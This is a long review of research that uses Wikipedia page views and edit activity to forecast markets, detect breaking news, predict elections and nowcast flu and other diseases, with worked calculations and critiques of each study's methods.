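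However, the comparison may understate the effect of Wikipedia views. The Wikipedia series for the stock market has a minimum of zero, although a typical day had about 550 views and 95% of days had more than 350. The study's other statistics fit a series with zeros on about 1.5% of days, or roughly 40 in all, almost certainly because data were missing. Because a drop from 550 to zero is enormous on a logarithmic scale, those days would account for about four-fifths of the variation in the series and pull the estimated effect toward zero. If the Wikipedia series for all ten economic topics had gaps on the same days, that would also help explain why the study found that they behaved almost identically. With clean data, the effect might be about five times larger, but that would still be less than a third of Google's.

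These counts also come from articles on general market topics. They leave out the articles on the 404 companies, so they don't show whether a jump in views of Apple's article comes before a volatile day for Apple shares.

Page views partly duplicate Google search data. *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (Mitsuo Yoshida and colleagues, 2015) compared monthly page views with monthly search frequency. For articles with more than 1,000 views a day, the correlation was 0.72, so each series accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Hardly any of Wei and Wang's companies had that many views, and the correlation could be much weaker for the rest.

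Wikipedia has a practical advantage over Google Trends, the public source of search data, because it publishes actual counts. Google Trends reports an index from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest day in the period requested, and gives daily figures only for short periods. Cergol and Omladic had to join overlapping batches to get a long daily series, as did Halousková and Lyócsa. Rounding the index adds errors, especially for companies that few people search for.

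Gaar, Moritz and Schiereck (2021), in *The Impact of Media Attention on the Illiquidity of Stocks*, compared Wikipedia views, Google searches and news for financial technology companies around the world from 2015 to 2019. They measured how much investors traded the shares and how easily they could trade without moving the price. Wikipedia views were the most closely linked to trading at the same time, but Google searches and news were more useful for predicting later trading. For all three measures, the relation with trading changed from positive to negative over the following week.

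They chose this industry partly because most of the companies sell to other businesses. People who look up a consumer brand are often customers, and this must be true on Wikipedia too. Many readers of Disney's article, for example, are probably interested in its films. This may partly explain why Moat and colleagues found a weaker signal in company articles than in economics articles. It also suggests that researchers should look for investors among the readers of obscure articles, although there is less data on these.

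*AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) describes a system that uses public attention to help detect market manipulation rather than to forecast. It flags periods when a share's price and the attention it receives are both unusual, so that investigators can look into them. The system's listed sources include Wikipedia page views, but the demonstration used constructed stand-ins for the attention data, so it provides no evidence about real page views.

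Investors may learn something from edits that they can't learn from page views. Gaar and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Rubin and Rubin, who used how often a company's article was edited as a measure of how much information people were processing about the company. Companies whose articles were edited more often had better-informed investors and analysts, and analysts' forecasts for them were more accurate.

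Unlike the others in this section, this prediction is about how far to trust the people who forecast a company's results, rather than whether the company will do well. A high rate of editing over months would be enough, which avoids the problem that most articles have too few edits for a daily or weekly signal. The obvious rival explanation is size, since large and famous companies have more analysts, more published information and more Wikipedia editors. To show that edits add something, a researcher would have to compare companies of similar size with similar numbers of analysts and check whether the more heavily edited ones still had more accurate forecasts.

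## News detection: whether Wikipedia activity runs ahead of breaking stories

A signal that appears after an event can still be early enough for a news desk, which only has to hear about the event before its competitors do, whereas a share trader needs to know about a price move before it happens.

Computer scientists call this task first story detection. A program reads a stream of messages in order and picks out the first message about each new event, meaning something that happens at a particular time and place. If the stream contains a football score, a report that a ferry has sunk off Zanzibar, three more messages about the ferry and a complaint about the weather, the program should return the first ferry message and skip the other three. The program detects events that have already happened rather than forecasting them, and the aim is to report them before other sources do. It does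 well if it reports the sinking within minutes, misses few events and raises few false alarms.

Early research on event detection used articles from news agencies, where nearly every item is newsworthy, but Twitter is much messier. In his doctoral thesis, *Real-time Event Detection in Massive Streams*, Petrović (2012) found that a program looking only for tweets unlike any earlier ones was right less than 1% of the time, because trivial tweets, such as remarks about breakfast, are usually new too.

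### Matching tweets to jumps in page views

*Bieber no more* (Osborne, Petrović and colleagues, 2012) used Wikipedia page views to filter out false alarms from a system that detects breaking news on Twitter. The filter works because people look up a singer who has died but rarely look anything up because of a spam message.

The team collected about 2 million tweets a day from June 30 to July 24, 2011. The program treated a tweet as the possible start of a story if no earlier tweet was similar, then waited briefly to collect follow-ups into a cluster. One typical tweet represented each cluster. The team kept only clusters of more than 30 tweets, which left 235 candidate stories. About 80% of these were spurious, leaving fewer than 50 real ones.

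For Wikipedia, the team divided each English article's hourly views by the site's total for that hour, which removes most of the daily cycle in readership, and then took the logarithm. The program kept a moving 48-hour window of these values for each article and flagged the article when the newest value was more than 3.5 standard deviations above the window's mean.

If the mean is 5.0, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the new reading is 6.6, the reading is (6.6 − 5.0) / 0.4 = 4 deviations above the mean, so the program flags the article. If these were natural logarithms of plain view counts, the article would normally draw about 150 views an hour and would just have drawn about 735. It would have needed about 600 to be flagged. An article with the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.1 would need about 210, so a smaller rise is enough when readership is very steady.

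The test produces too many flags to serve as a news feed. If readings followed a normal distribution, an article would cross the threshold by chance about once in 4,300 hours, or twice a year. A million articles would produce more than 200 false flags an hour. The real number is probably higher, because Petrović found that hourly views have a much longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and taking logarithms only shortens it. Osborne and colleagues got 625,000 flags in 25 days, so they used them only to check the tweets.

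The program compared the words in each cluster's typical tweet with the titles of flagged articles, ignoring usernames, hashtags and common words such as "is". The usual measure for this is cosine similarity. If every word counts equally, it is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. "Yao Ming retired" shares two words with the title "Yao Ming", so the similarity is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, and the distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, is 0.18. "Amy whinehouse is dead", a real tweet from the data, misspells the surname and so shares only "Amy" with the title "Amy Winehouse", which gives a distance of 0.59. A tweet that shares no words with any flagged title has a distance of 1.

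Two judges then labeled the top 100 stories ranked by Wikipedia match and the top 100 ranked by cluster size. The size ranking did better among the first ten, because the very largest clusters tended to be about real events, but the Wikipedia ranking was better throughout the rest. The five largest clusters included a gift card offer, a message about a free iPad and an invitation to take a quiz. The five best Wikipedia matches were about the death of Amy Winehouse, Yao Ming's retirement, Derek Jeter's 3,000th hit, the ESPY sports awards and the Fourth of July.

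A jump in views needn't mean news, as the Fourth of July shows. Precision, the share of reported stories that were real events, never got much above 40% in either ranking, compared with about 20% for taking the candidates in random order.

The method also can't flag a new article, because the article has no earlier views to compare with. Osborne and colleagues tried counting every newly requested page as a possible event. That multiplied the number of flagged pages by about fifty, and most of the additions were spurious, including some mistyped titles.

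### How far behind Twitter?

To measure the lag, Osborne and colleagues shifted one stream in time relative to the other and recalculated the distance between each story and its nearest flagged Wikipedia title at each offset. Real stories should match best when the offset equals the true lag. The distances should also vary most at that offset, because real stories move closer to Wikipedia titles while spurious ones stay far away.

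| Alignment | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia 3 hours behind | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| Wikipedia 2 hours behind | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia 1 hour behind | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| No lag | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| Wikipedia 1 hour ahead | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| Wikipedia 2 hours ahead | 0.84 | 2.6 |

The best match has Wikipedia two hours behind, a figure later papers often cite, but the evidence for it is very thin. With 235 stories and a standard deviation of about 3, each mean has a standard error of about 0.2, four times the gap between 0.78 and 0.83. Every row uses the same stories, so a paired comparison might separate the rows better, but the team didn't report one. A one-hour alignment is also no better than none, which is odd if the true lag is close to two hours.

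The standard deviations look wrong. Cosine distances between word counts lie between 0 and 1, so a set of them with a mean of 0.78 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.41. Either the team used another distance or the column is in different units. If the figures are ten times too large, the gap is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

Petrović's thesis has better evidence. For 27 events from the summer of 2011, Petrović compared the time of the first tweet with the time a related Wikipedia article was first flagged, this time using a 24-hour window and a threshold of seven deviations. In the results table, Wikipedia was later than Twitter on 19 events, earlier on one, and missed seven, though the accompanying text gives 20 later and six missed. When Wikipedia was later, the median lag was 1 hour 22 minutes.

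Petrović also timed the same events in articles from eight news sources, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*. When the articles appeared later than the tweets, the median lag was 28 minutes.

| Event | First news article, relative to first tweet | First Wikipedia flag, relative to first tweet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amy Winehouse dies | 30 min after | 1 h 49 min after |
| Earthquake in Virginia | 8 min after | 1 h 7 min after |
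| Car bomb in Oslo | 18 min after | 1 h 22 min after |
| Google plans to buy Motorola Mobility | 3 min before | 1 h 22 min after |
| Ferry sinks off Zanzibar | 2 min before | 1 h 4 min after |
| Famine declared in Somalia | 3 min after | never |

News sources were ahead of Wikipedia on all 18 events that have a time for both. One of these was the arrest of the war crimes suspect Goran Hadžić, the only event on which Wikipedia beat Twitter. Wikipedia's flag came about 20 hours before the first tweet, but the news broke in other languages and Petrović's data covered only English tweets. The first news article came nearly two hours before the flag.

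Much of the delay comes from the hourly totals rather than from slow readers. If the subject of the article with 150 views an hour dies at 2:50 p.m. and readers immediately start arriving at 1,500 views an hour, the hour's total is only about 370 by 3:00, which isn't enough for a flag. The program flags the article at 4:00, 70 minutes after the death. For deaths spread evenly over the hour, this article's lag would range from 20 to 80 minutes and average 50. Petrović puts the minimum average lag for any article at 30 minutes.

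Tolomei, Orlando and colleagues reached a similar answer with far more subjects in *Twitter Anticipates Bursts of Requests for Wikipedia Articles*. They took about 260 million American tweets from the first 15 days of November 2012 and found the 50 most-mentioned people, places and things in each hour, which gave them 1,280 subjects. They then compared each subject's hourly mentions with its hourly Wikipedia views at different lags. For more than 40% of subjects, the correlation was highest when views lagged mentions by one hour, and the average correlation for those subjects was 0.60.

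About a third of the pairs matched best with Wikipedia ahead of Twitter, but many of these matches are probably chance, because their average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.29 for leads of up to four hours. Some were errors. For example, the program linked tweets about the rapper Jim Jones to the article on the cult leader of the same name. The sample also included only subjects that were popular on Twitter, so the study would have missed any that thousands of people looked up on Wikipedia without tweeting about them.

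Tweets and the Wikipedia views that follow an hour later could both be responses to the same television report, so the delay doesn't show that tweets send people to Wikipedia. The same problem affects *WikiReddit* (2025), which covers Wikipedia links posted on Reddit. It divides an article's views on the day someone posts a link to it by its average daily views in the week before. But people tend to post links to subjects that are already in the news, so the ratio includes both readers who came from Reddit and readers who would have come anyway.

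### Watching edits instead of views

Edits were a weaker signal than views for films and the Dow, largely because most articles get so few edits. That scarcity helps in detecting news, since five edits to one article within a few minutes are very unlikely to be routine. Wikipedia also publishes each edit as soon as it is saved, so there is no need to wait for hourly view totals.

Steiner, van Hooland and Summers (2013), in *MJ no more*, built a program on this idea, the Wikipedia Live Monitor. It followed edits to 42 language editions, each with at least 100,000 articles, and grouped articles on the same subject across languages. When a meteor exploded over the Russian region of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, for example, one group included the Russian, English, Portuguese and Catalan articles, with 12 edits by nine people. The program marked a group as possible breaking news if it met four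 conditions:

- at least five edits
- no more than 60 seconds between edits
- at least two editors
- no more than 240 seconds since the last edit

Two people arguing over a sentence could meet all four conditions, so the program then searched Twitter, Facebook and Google+ for the article's title in each language. A person read the results and decided whether something had really happened. This check relied on the team's expectation that social networks would be slightly ahead of Wikipedia.

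The resignation of Pope Benedict XVI on February 11, 2013 shows how fast the method could be. Vatican Radio announced it at 10:57:47 UTC, and Reuters tweeted it at 10:59. The English article had edits at 10:58, 10:59 and 11:02, and the French one at 11:00, 11:00 and 11:01. Together they reached five edits at 11:01, two minutes after Reuters. The English article alone had only three edits by 11:02. The team says the program would have reported the news at 11:01, but the logged times have no seconds, so it isn't certain that every gap between edits was 60 seconds or less.

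Steiner and colleagues argued that the two-hour lag was an overestimate, at least for edits. In a section titled "Premature evaluation", they guessed that the delay was about 30 minutes for ordinary breaking news and five minutes or less for events such as celebrity deaths. They had set the four thresholds by watching several hours of edits and adjusting the numbers until the program caught the major stories of the moment. They reported that random checks had gone well, but didn't count false alarms or missed events.

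Three years later, Freire, Manca and colleagues independently tested a version of the method in *Graph-Based Breaking News Detection on Wikipedia* (2016), running it on the English Wikipedia for 17 days in October 2015. They ignored edits that editors had marked as minor and found that a threshold of five editors within 30 minutes worked best. The program flagged 73 articles, and two engineers judged that 49 of them (67%) reflected a real event. A rival method, which linked articles edited by the same person, found 117 real events among 168 candidates (70%), but it needed the whole day's edits and so couldn't report events until the day was over.

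Those scores are much better than the 40% or less of the Twitter rankings, but Freire and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same 17 days, which inflates the scores. Of the 49 real events, 29 were in sport or entertainment, where many events, such as football matches, are scheduled in advance, so an alert that one has taken place adds little. Freire and colleagues also didn't compare the time of each flag with the first news report, so the test shows that bursts of editing usually mean something has happened, but not that they come before the news coverage.

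Other researchers have used edits to look back at events. Georgescu, Kanhabua and colleagues (2013), in *Extracting Event-Related Information from Article Updates in Wikipedia*, studied how bursts, wording and editors' annotations can separate edits about an event from routine changes. *Temporal Summarization of Event-Related Updates in Wikipedia* (Georgescu, Pham and colleagues, 2013) describes the website they built from this method. For a given article, the site looks for periods when the rate of edits passes a threshold. A classifier trained on 10,680 hand-labeled edits, 2,616 of them related to events, then discards routine edits. The site groups the changed sentences and puts them on a timeline.

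The main example is the American actor Charlie Sheen. On September 8, 2009, he appealed to President Obama for a new investigation of the September 11 attacks, and on December 25 he was arrested. The timeline dates these events September 12 and December 29, both four days late. The delay doesn't matter to a historian, and the site recovers details that editors later cut from the article. But the delay shows that a burst of edits can peak days after the first edit, and a news desk would need the first edit.

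### Minutes for some subjects, years for others

Wikipedia's editors react very quickly to news about famous subjects. According to Michigan Public's *Fastest was in the west* (2022), people rushed to update Queen Elizabeth II's article within seconds of the first reputable reports of her death, which appeared at 17:31 UTC on September 8, 2022. The first change was only to say that Elizabeth "was" Queen. At the peak, more than 300 versions were being saved at once. Edit conflicts, in which one person saves a change while another is still working on the same text, rose sharply. Saves that fail this way never reach the edit log, so a program that counts edits would have underestimated the rush.

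*Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, reports that editors begin updating the average person's article on the day that person dies. *Diving deep into an earthquake Wikipedia article* (Villar, 2026) reports that an editor created an article about a magnitude 7.8 earthquake off Sarangani province in the Philippines ten minutes after it struck on June 8, 2026. A program using Osborne and colleagues' method would have had no earlier views of that article to compare with, but one that watched for bursts of editing could have flagged the article as soon as a few more people edited it.

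Wikipedia editors work from published sources. Benton (2026), in *At 25, Wikipedia shows news doesn't need to look like news*, describes editors arriving at a new article within minutes and drawing on news reports to write it. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2017) studied how new people and events pass from the news into Wikipedia. Apart from the rare edit that comes before an official announcement, an article that depends on news reports can't cover a story before the news does, though it may cover it before a particular reader's favorite newspaper.

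Editors can be very slow to correct articles when hardly anyone is paying attention. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) identified 1,181 citations to retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Just over half were already in Wikipedia when the journal retracted the paper, and the median time to correct those was 3.68 years.

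A burst detector would almost never notice a retraction, even though a retraction is news and often has an exact date. Petrović's events show a milder version of the problem. The seven that Wikipedia missed include the declaration of famine in Somalia and the raising of the US debt ceiling, two of the more important stories of that summer, along with three items about people killed in the English riots who weren't famous enough to have their own articles. Views and edits jump when many people want to know more about a subject that already has a recognizable title, so they are much better at detecting the death of a singer than a policy decision or the death of someone the public doesn't know.

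### What a late signal can still do

Petrović measured how much waiting for Wikipedia page views improves the detection of news on Twitter. A program took clusters of tweets that had formed within ten minutes, matched each to the most similar Wikipedia title, and kept the cluster if that article's views were far enough above normal. Using only the page views available at that point, 13% of the clusters it kept were real stories, and it found 26% of the 27 test events. With one more hour of page views, 28% were real stories and it found 30% of the events.

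The 26% and 30% shares correspond to seven and eight events, so the extra hour barely changed what the program found, but it cut the false alarms from nearly seven for each real story to fewer than three. Petrović considered an hour's delay unacceptable for real-time detection and settled for the weaker filter. Someone choosing stories for the next morning's newsletter could wait the extra hour. Benton describes a weekly newsletter, the Weeklypedia, that simply lists the articles with the most edits, and its readers don't mind that the news is several days old.

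Page views can also help identify what people are talking about. The hashtag "#sochi" normally refers to a Russian city, but in February 2014 most people used it for the Winter Olympics there. *Semantic Annotation for Microblog Topics Using Wikipedia Temporal Information* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that matches trending hashtags to Wikipedia articles. The program used the words in the tweets, the text that editors had recently added to each article, and whether the article's daily views rose and fell with use of the hashtag. It beat the competing methods by 17% to 28%.

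A lag does little harm here because the program could shift one series in time to find the best fit, and it included edits from the day after the hashtag's burst. The same approach would probably have distinguished the two men called Jim Jones, since only the rapper's article should have gained readers when he was trending.

Tolomei and colleagues suggested using Twitter trends to predict Wikipedia traffic, rather than the reverse. If a subject starts trending, Wikipedia's servers could load its article into fast memory before the readers arrive. An hour's warning is plenty for that, and a false alarm does almost no harm.

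## Elections, epidemics and armed conflict: forecasts checked against official results

Researchers can check Wikipedia-based estimates of votes, flu cases and battle deaths against independent published counts. These counts arrive on different schedules. American flu figures come out one to two weeks late, conflict forecasters often work with monthly totals, and elections to the European Parliament take place every five years. A forecaster can always assume that the next figure will equal the last known one, and Wikipedia data are useful only if they improve on this carry-forward forecast.

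### Three elections

*Can electoral popularity be predicted using socially generated big data?* (Yasseri and Bright, 2013) compared daily Wikipedia views and Google searches with national election results in Iran, Germany and Britain.

The best case was Iran's presidential election of June 14, 2013. Hassan Rouhani, an outsider a month earlier, won in the first round with 50.9% of the vote, against 16.5% for the runner-up. The most favorable poll had given him 42%, which would have meant a run-off. By election day, the Persian article on Rouhani was drawing far more readers than those on the other candidates, and Google searches showed a similar gap. Neither source correctly identified the runner-up.

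For Britain's general election in May 2010, Wikipedia page views ranked the four main parties and their leaders in the right order, but the differences in views were tiny. The Conservatives won nearly twelve times as many votes as the UK Independence Party, so vote shares estimated from page views would have been badly wrong.

The forecasts were least accurate for Germany's election of September 2013. Page views greatly overstated support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a new anti-euro party that won 4.7% of the vote. Neither page views nor searches indicated that the Free Democrats, the junior partner in the government, were about to lose all their seats. Yasseri and Bright suspected that a party's decline becomes news, and that people then read about the party to find out what has gone wrong.

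The study, described in the paper as an exploratory test, presents charts instead of forecast vote shares, so it has no error figure to compare with a poll's.

### Why new parties get too many readers

Yasseri and Bright (2015), in *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction*, proposed and tested the explanation that voters look for information only when they need it to choose a party. A lifelong supporter learns little from an old party's article, but someone thinking of switching may learn a lot, especially about a new party.

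Suppose an old party wins 10 million votes, 9 million of them from people who also voted for it last time, and a new party wins 2 million. If 1% of repeat voters and 20% of new voters open their party's article, the old party gets 90,000 + 200,000 = 290,000 views and the new one gets 400,000. The new party has 58% of the views but only 17% of the votes. Views are a much better guide to the number of voters each party gained, 1 million and 2 million, but they don't reflect the voters a party lost. The old party would have the same 290,000 views if it had also lost 3 million supporters, which may be why the Free Democrats' collapse didn't show in page views.

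Yasseri and Bright tested their model on the 2009 and 2014 European Parliament elections in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In each country, they measured each party's share of the views of all the parties' articles in the week before the vote. The lead time is therefore a week at most, and most reading about the election happens in the last few days. The model also used newspaper mentions in the same week, whether the party was new, and whether it was in government.

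A party's share of page views had a correlation of only 0.05 with its share of the vote, compared with 0.84 for newspaper mentions. The British National Party in 2009 and the new Spanish party Podemos in 2014 had the most views in their countries, but neither came close to winning the most votes. The results were different for changes since the previous election.

| Outcome | Results | Adjusted R² without Wikipedia | Adjusted R² with Wikipedia |
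| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share | All 59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Vote share | 35 small parties | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Change in vote share | All 59 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Change in vote share | 35 small parties | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The third row is closest to a carry-forward test, because the change in a party's share is the error from assuming the last result will repeat. Newspaper coverage did not reduce that error, but adding page views cut the typical error by about a seventh.

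According to the fitted formula, an established party needs about 16% of the page views to keep its previous vote share, which is roughly the average share of views for a party in this data. With 40% of the views, an established party should gain about 9.6 percentage points and a new one about 4.8. The formula gives each point of a new party's view share less than half the weight it gives an established party's, to allow for people looking up new parties out of curiosity.

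These scores come from the same 59 results that set the weights, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy. The choice of parties also inflates them, because Yasseri and Bright included only parties that won more than 5% of the vote in one of the two elections, which nobody knows beforehand. This leaves out any new party that thousands of people looked up but hardly anyone voted for, and overestimating such a party is the mistake a forecaster would most want to avoid. They also left out opinion polls, which are a much more recent starting point than a result from five years earlier. In most countries, page views would have to improve on the latest poll to be worth using.

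They got better results for turnout. For 14 language editions, each tied mostly to one country, they compared the change in views of the general article on the election between 2009 and 2014 with the change in turnout. The correlation was 0.72, but only after they dropped Germany and the Czech Republic, a large share of the 14 cases, as outliers for which they had no good explanation.

*Wikipedia: A Challenger's Best Friend?* (2020) reports that in US congressional elections, incumbents' articles usually draw more traffic, but views of challengers' articles are significantly more predictive of success. The relation is strongest for challengers who seem to have a real chance. This fits the idea that people read about what they don't know. Voters already know the incumbent, so a challenger's readers are more likely to be people making up their minds.

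### Nowcasting flu

Some studies of disease call a nowcast a forecast. On Sunday, January 12, 2014, an estimate of flu in the week just ended was a nowcast because the people it counted had already fallen ill, even though the official figure was a week or two away. An estimate for the week ending February 8 was a forecast because most of the people who would be ill that week were still well.

The American figure is the share of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, collects it from a network of clinics. McIver and Brownstein (2014), in *Wikipedia Usage Estimates Prevalence of Influenza-Like Illness in the United States*, tried to nowcast it for 294 weeks between December 2007 and August 2013. Their formula was a Poisson regression,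 in which the inputs multiply each other's effects:

log(expected flu level) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The full model had 35 inputs, including views of articles such as "Influenza", "Fever" and "Tamiflu", views of Wikipedia's main page as a gauge of general traffic, and the year and month. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.27 percentage points, when the typical official level was 1.4%. Google Flu Trends, a public service that grew out of the 2009 search study, was off by an average of 0.42 points. It did especially badly in the severe winter of 2012–13, when it estimated a peak of 10.6% and the true peak was 6.1%.

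The comparison is less favorable to Wikipedia than it looks. Google did better in other years, and it estimated the height of the peak more closely than the Wikipedia models in four seasons out of six. McIver and Brownstein report that the full model found the right peak week 17% more often than Google, which means three seasons out of six instead of two. They also seem to have calculated the 0.27 on the same weeks they used to fit the model.

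McIver and Brownstein ran one test that separated early years from late ones. A smaller model with 26 inputs, built on data from 2007–2010, had a correlation of 0.985 with the official figures for 2011–2013. The same kind of model had a correlation of only 0.938 over the whole period, so the higher result is odd for a test on unseen years. The year is also one of the inputs, and data that stop in 2010 can't provide a weight for 2012. McIver and Brownstein may have kept the chosen articles but re-estimated the weights on the later data, which would make the test much easier.

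The study doesn't compare its estimates with a baseline that repeats the previous week's official flu level. Its official figures give a rough idea of how well that baseline would do. In the week after the seasonal peak, the level changed by 0.36 points in early 2008, 0.20 in early 2009, 0.17 in the autumn of 2009 and 1.42 at the end of 2012. In summer the level is low and changes much less. Repeating a one-week-old figure might therefore give an average error close to 0.27 points, though a two-week-old figure would do worse.

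Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, properly tested whether Google data improves on estimates made from past flu levels alone, which others had argued could be equally good. They compared a model based on past levels with one that added Google Flu Trends. On weeks the models hadn't seen, the addition cut the average error in estimates of the current week's flu levels by between 16.0% and 52.7%. A similar gain from Wikipedia data is plausible, since Wikipedia readers often arrive through Google, but the study didn't measure it.

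In *A general method for estimating the prevalence of influenza-like-symptoms with Wikipedia data*, De Toni, Consonni and Montresor (2021) extended the method to Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. They selected articles automatically by following links to and from "Influenza", and reported results as good as those of earlier methods. They held out each of the four winters from 2015–16 to 2018–19 in turn, which is stricter than testing on the weeks used for fitting. But they trained most versions on later winters as well as earlier ones, which a real forecaster can't do. The inputs were page views and the week of the year, not the latest flu level.

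### From one disease to fourteen cases

In *Global Disease Monitoring and Forecasting with Wikipedia*, Generous, Fairchild and colleagues (2014) tested 14 combinations of disease and country, covering seven diseases and nine countries, over about three years each. They used language as a stand-in for country, so views of Polish-language articles represented Poland. For each combination, they started with the disease's own article and related ones on symptoms, treatments and germs. They kept the ten articles whose views correlated most strongly with official case counts, and fitted a linear formula to estimate cases from those views.

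To test forecasting, they shifted the page views in time. For a seven-day forecast, they matched each day's views with the cases a week later, selected ten articles again and fitted a new formula. They repeated this for every shift from 28 days back to 28 days ahead. The table gives R² for ten of the combinations.

| Disease and country | Same day | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
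| Flu, United States | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Flu, Japan | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Flu, Poland | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Flu, Thailand | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Dengue, Brazil | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Tuberculosis, China | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| HIV/AIDS, China | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Cholera, Haiti | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Plague, United States | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
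| Ebola, Uganda and DR Congo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Generous and colleagues counted eight of the 14 disease-country pairs as successes, judging by visual inspection as well as by score. They classed dengue in Thailand as a success with a score of 0.55, but HIV/AIDS in China as a failure at 0.62 because the fluctuations in the official data looked like noise.

Some of the middling R² scores mean very little because they come from short series. Official figures for tuberculosis, dengue in Thailand and HIV/AIDS in China were monthly, which leaves about 37 data points each. Ten random predictors would give an R² of about 0.28 on a series that short, and choosing the ten best from a longer list would raise it further. The flu series are weekly and have more than 150 points, so their scores don't have this problem.

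A flu season rises and falls over many weeks, so any series that closely follows this week's flu level will also follow next week's fairly closely, as will this week's level itself. The flu scores at 7 and 14 days may therefore reflect this slow change rather than foresight. The 0.90 for the United States can't show that Wikipedia readers were ahead of the epidemic unless it is compared with the score of a forecast that simply carries the current flu level forward.

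Generous and colleagues hoped that Wikipedia page views could predict disease cases. Flu takes one to four days to develop after infection and dengue three to 14, so people might read about an illness when a relative or colleague has it, shortly before they get sick themselves. That could explain a lead of several days, but it is hard to see how it could explain one of four weeks.

Most of the same team withdrew the claim in *Measuring Global Disease with Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Osthus et al., 2017). They fitted thousands of models for six diseases in four countries, varying the forecast horizon and the amount and age of the training data. They found "very little forecasting value" and argued that theory gave reason to expect this. The nowcasting results were better. Choosing articles by how closely their subject relates to the disease improved the estimates, and old training data did little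 harm.

The choice of articles matters because interest in unrelated topics can follow the same seasonal pattern as a disease. De Toni and colleagues cite Priedhorsky's demonstration that pages such as "Basketball" can make flu estimates worse. The American basketball season runs through the winter, as flu does, so views of the article can closely match several years of flu data and then stop matching when flu arrives early.

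### When people read because of the news

In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, became a worldwide news story, and traffic to Wikipedia's flu articles rose sharply. Daily views of "Influenza" averaged about 31,000 over the whole study and reached a maximum of 334,000.

McIver and Brownstein concluded that their model coped with the spike, but the full version's average error was 0.48 points in the four weeks of heaviest coverage, compared with 0.27 overall. Those weeks were part of the data used to fit the model. A regression with more than 30 articles can offset a spike in one article with a spike in another, for instance by giving "Swine influenza" a negative weight. This works for the scare in the fitted data but might fail in the next one, when readers go to different articles.

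In three of the cases that Generous and colleagues tested, views by people with no contact with the disease hid the signal. News coverage was part of the reason in only one of them, cholera in Haiti. That outbreak reached 4,200 cases in one day, but few Haitians had internet access, and readers elsewhere were following a major news story. Ebola and plague had few cases but attracted readers all year round. A large Ebola outbreak in those years meant tens of cases, and plague in the United States peaked at three. Ebola views were also higher in midweek than at weekends, a pattern typical of office and school hours and unrelated to infection.

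COVID-19 is the clearest case, because news, illness and internet access were all widespread. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares weekly Wikipedia views and Reddit comments with news coverage and case numbers in four countries. Views and comments rose with the first wave of coverage, then fell sharply while cases and news coverage stayed high. News volume followed case numbers closely, much more so than Wikipedia views did.

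Page views peaked before cases did in all four countries, so they were strictly a leading indicator, but a very poor one. A forecaster who saw views falling would have expected the epidemic to fade while it was still growing. As with new political parties, people probably read the article once to learn what the subject is and don't come back each week, so most readers come in the first weeks of a new disease.

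Researchers can separate the effects of news and illness on page views only if they measure both. *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* measures both, comparing daily American views of 128 Wikipedia articles on the Zika virus in 2016 with reported cases and the volume of online and television news. Its page-view data include readers' locations, unlike the public hourly counts.

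### Forecasting a whole flu season

In November 2013 the CDC opened a competition to forecast the 2013–14 flu season with help from internet data. For their entry, Hickmann, Fairchild and colleagues developed a method that combines a model of how flu spreads with a weekly estimate of current flu levels from Wikipedia data. They described it in *Forecasting the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Using Wikipedia* (2015).

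The spread model divides the population into people who can still catch flu (S), people who are infected but not yet infectious (E), people who are infectious (I) and people who have recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(t) S^ν I
dE/dt = β(t) S^ν I − θE
dI/dt = θE − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β(t) is the rate of transmission, which is highest in winter, and ν allows for people not mixing evenly. The other two rates are the reciprocals of average times, so an incubation of four days means θ is 1/4 per day. People only move from S to E to I to R, so the model produces one rise and one fall.

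Wikipedia's part was to fill in the latest week, for which no official figure existed yet:

flu this week = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅ + 0.955 × flu last week

The five x terms are views of the articles "Influenza", "Human Flu", "Influenza A virus", "Influenza B virus" and "Oseltamivir" (the drug sold as Tamiflu), each as a share of all English Wikipedia traffic. Each week the program ran 300 versions of the spread model and compared them with the last two official figures and the Wikipedia estimate. It then shifted the settings toward the versions that matched and simulated the season again from August.

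The baseline forecast for each week was the average for that week in past seasons. Hickmann and colleagues scored both forecasts by a distance that, for a single figure, is the error divided by the forecast's standard deviation. Until about a month before the peak, their method's distance was 10% to 20% smaller than the baseline's. After the peak in the last week of December, the baseline was clearly better. In the model, no one was left to infect, while in reality a second strain, influenza B, was keeping flu levels up.

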